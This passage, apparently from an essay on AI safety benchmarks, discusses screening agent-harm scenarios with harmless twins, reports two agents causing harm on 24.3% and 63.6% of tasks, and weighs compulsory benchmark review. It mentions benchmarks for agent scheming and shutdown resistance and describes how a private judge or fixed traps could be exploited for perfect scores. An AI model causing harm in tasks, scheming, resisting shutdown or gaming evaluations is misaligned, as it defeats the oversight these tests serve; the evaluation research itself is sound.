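A total score can hide a serious weakness. A proposal that scores 5 on four qualities, 3 on novelty and 1 on verifiable outcomes totals 24 and passes this stage, although nobody may be able to tell whether the agent did harm. A minimum score for each quality would stop such a proposal from passing.

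Each surviving scenario also gets a harmless twin, which requires similar work but has no trap. An agent's safety score counts only the tasks whose twins it completed in all four attempts, so it gets no credit for avoiding harm on work it can't do. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol, both working through the coding software Codex, each passed 97.2% of the twins. Qwen3.8-Max caused harm at least once in four attempts on 24.3% of the eligible tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so on 63.6%. Their equal pass rates on the twins make it unlikely that a difference in ability explains this gap.

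The screening does not address every warning sign. The tasks are public, and the traps are fixed, so a developer could train an agent to recognize them. To find out whether the screening improves transfer, someone would have to build a sample of the rejected scenarios and compare how well gains on the accepted and rejected scenarios predict behavior elsewhere.

### The argument for compulsory review

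Benchmarks influence what researchers work on, as TOFU and WMDP did in unlearning. A review that found the faults in these two benchmarks before adoption would have taken a tiny fraction of the work that researchers put into fitting methods to them. Correcting a benchmark later is harder because researchers need to compare new results with old ones, which keeps even a discredited benchmark in use.

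Voluntary caution has not worked well so far. Most builders don't say what their benchmarks leave out, and although the WMDP paper did warn about its benchmark's gaps, some researchers still tested on nothing else. Users can't easily make up for this themselves. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, lacks the time and expertise to train a question-blind classifier on every benchmark in the company's report, so it makes sense for someone to run the check once and publish the result.

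Many repairs are also easy. Reuel and colleagues found that only 3 of 24 benchmarks had a visible indicator that their code passed its automated tests, although one is simple to add. They attribute most poor benchmarks to a lack of knowledge rather than bad intentions. If they are right, builders would often learn of a problem through a compulsory check and be glad to fix it.

### The argument against it

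Meeting a benchmark review's requirements takes time and money, which large laboratories can spare more easily than a graduate student can. In their checklist, Yu and colleagues ask builders to involve affected communities and to compare test results with how common each risk is in real use, and they acknowledge that such demands could widen existing inequalities. Reuel and colleagues have the same worry about requiring domain experts, because researchers without the right connections may be unable to recruit them. Fewer ideas about harm will be tested if these requirements reduce the number of groups that can publish benchmarks.

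Early measures of a new risk are usually crude. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, six mainly test for dangerous tendencies in the agents themselves, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. All six date from 2025 or 2026 and use sandboxes, and five measure only safety. A rule requiring realistic software would have blocked all six and left researchers with almost no public evidence about those risks.

Reviewers will also reject good benchmarks. In the earlier invented example, banning every benchmark with the warning sign would stop 32 bad ones and lose 36 good ones. Even with unpaid reviewers, the ban would be worthwhile only if adopting a bad benchmark did at least 36/32, or about 1.1, times as much damage as losing a good one. Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't tell whether a ban would do more good than harm.

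Approval would also become outdated, because a model that can exploit a benchmark's cues may not exist at the time of review, as happened with SWAG, which BERT later solved. An old certificate could then make people more confident in a benchmark than if it had never been reviewed.

These objections are strong against a ban on publishing unreviewed benchmarks, but much weaker against requiring review only when a regulator, company or conference wants to rely on one. Few benchmarks become that influential, so reviewers could examine each more thoroughly, and the organization relying on the score could pay for the review. Researchers could still publish an experimental test of scheming without permission. When reviewers are wrong, publishing their findings would also do less damage than a ban, because users could disagree with the findings.

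### Private tests, expiry dates and narrower claims

Some of the benefits may be available without a formal review.

Keeping test items private makes it harder to train on them. AILuminate also keeps its automated judge private. A developer with access to the judge could use it to filter out every reply it rates unsafe, which would guarantee a perfect score even where the judge is wrong. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for surface cues or wrong labels, and it doesn't stop developers from imitating the test's published design. A trusted outside group could inspect the private items and publish the results of its checks, though everyone else would have to trust those results.

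An expiry date deals with aging more directly. The one developer in the interviews who made regular updates also estimated an expiry date for each dataset, since published prompts soon end up in training data. A fixed date is crude because some benchmarks become too easy within months, while ImageNet stayed useful for much longer. Li and colleagues suggest shared standards for when to update or retire a benchmark, such as when it saturates or when its prompts differ increasingly from real ones. Replacing a test breaks the comparison with older results, so its builders should run the same models on both versions before retiring the old one.

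Making narrower claims takes the least effort. Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers report an "observed rate" of failure on the test and avoid calling it a probability of harm. Benchmark builders could also put the limits in the name of the score, since readers are more likely to skip a limitations section than a label. "Refusal rate on 520 direct requests in English" is clumsy but much harder to mistake for a measure of overall safety. A narrower name would not stop researchers from spending years improving the score. That is the main reason to check influential benchmarks as well.
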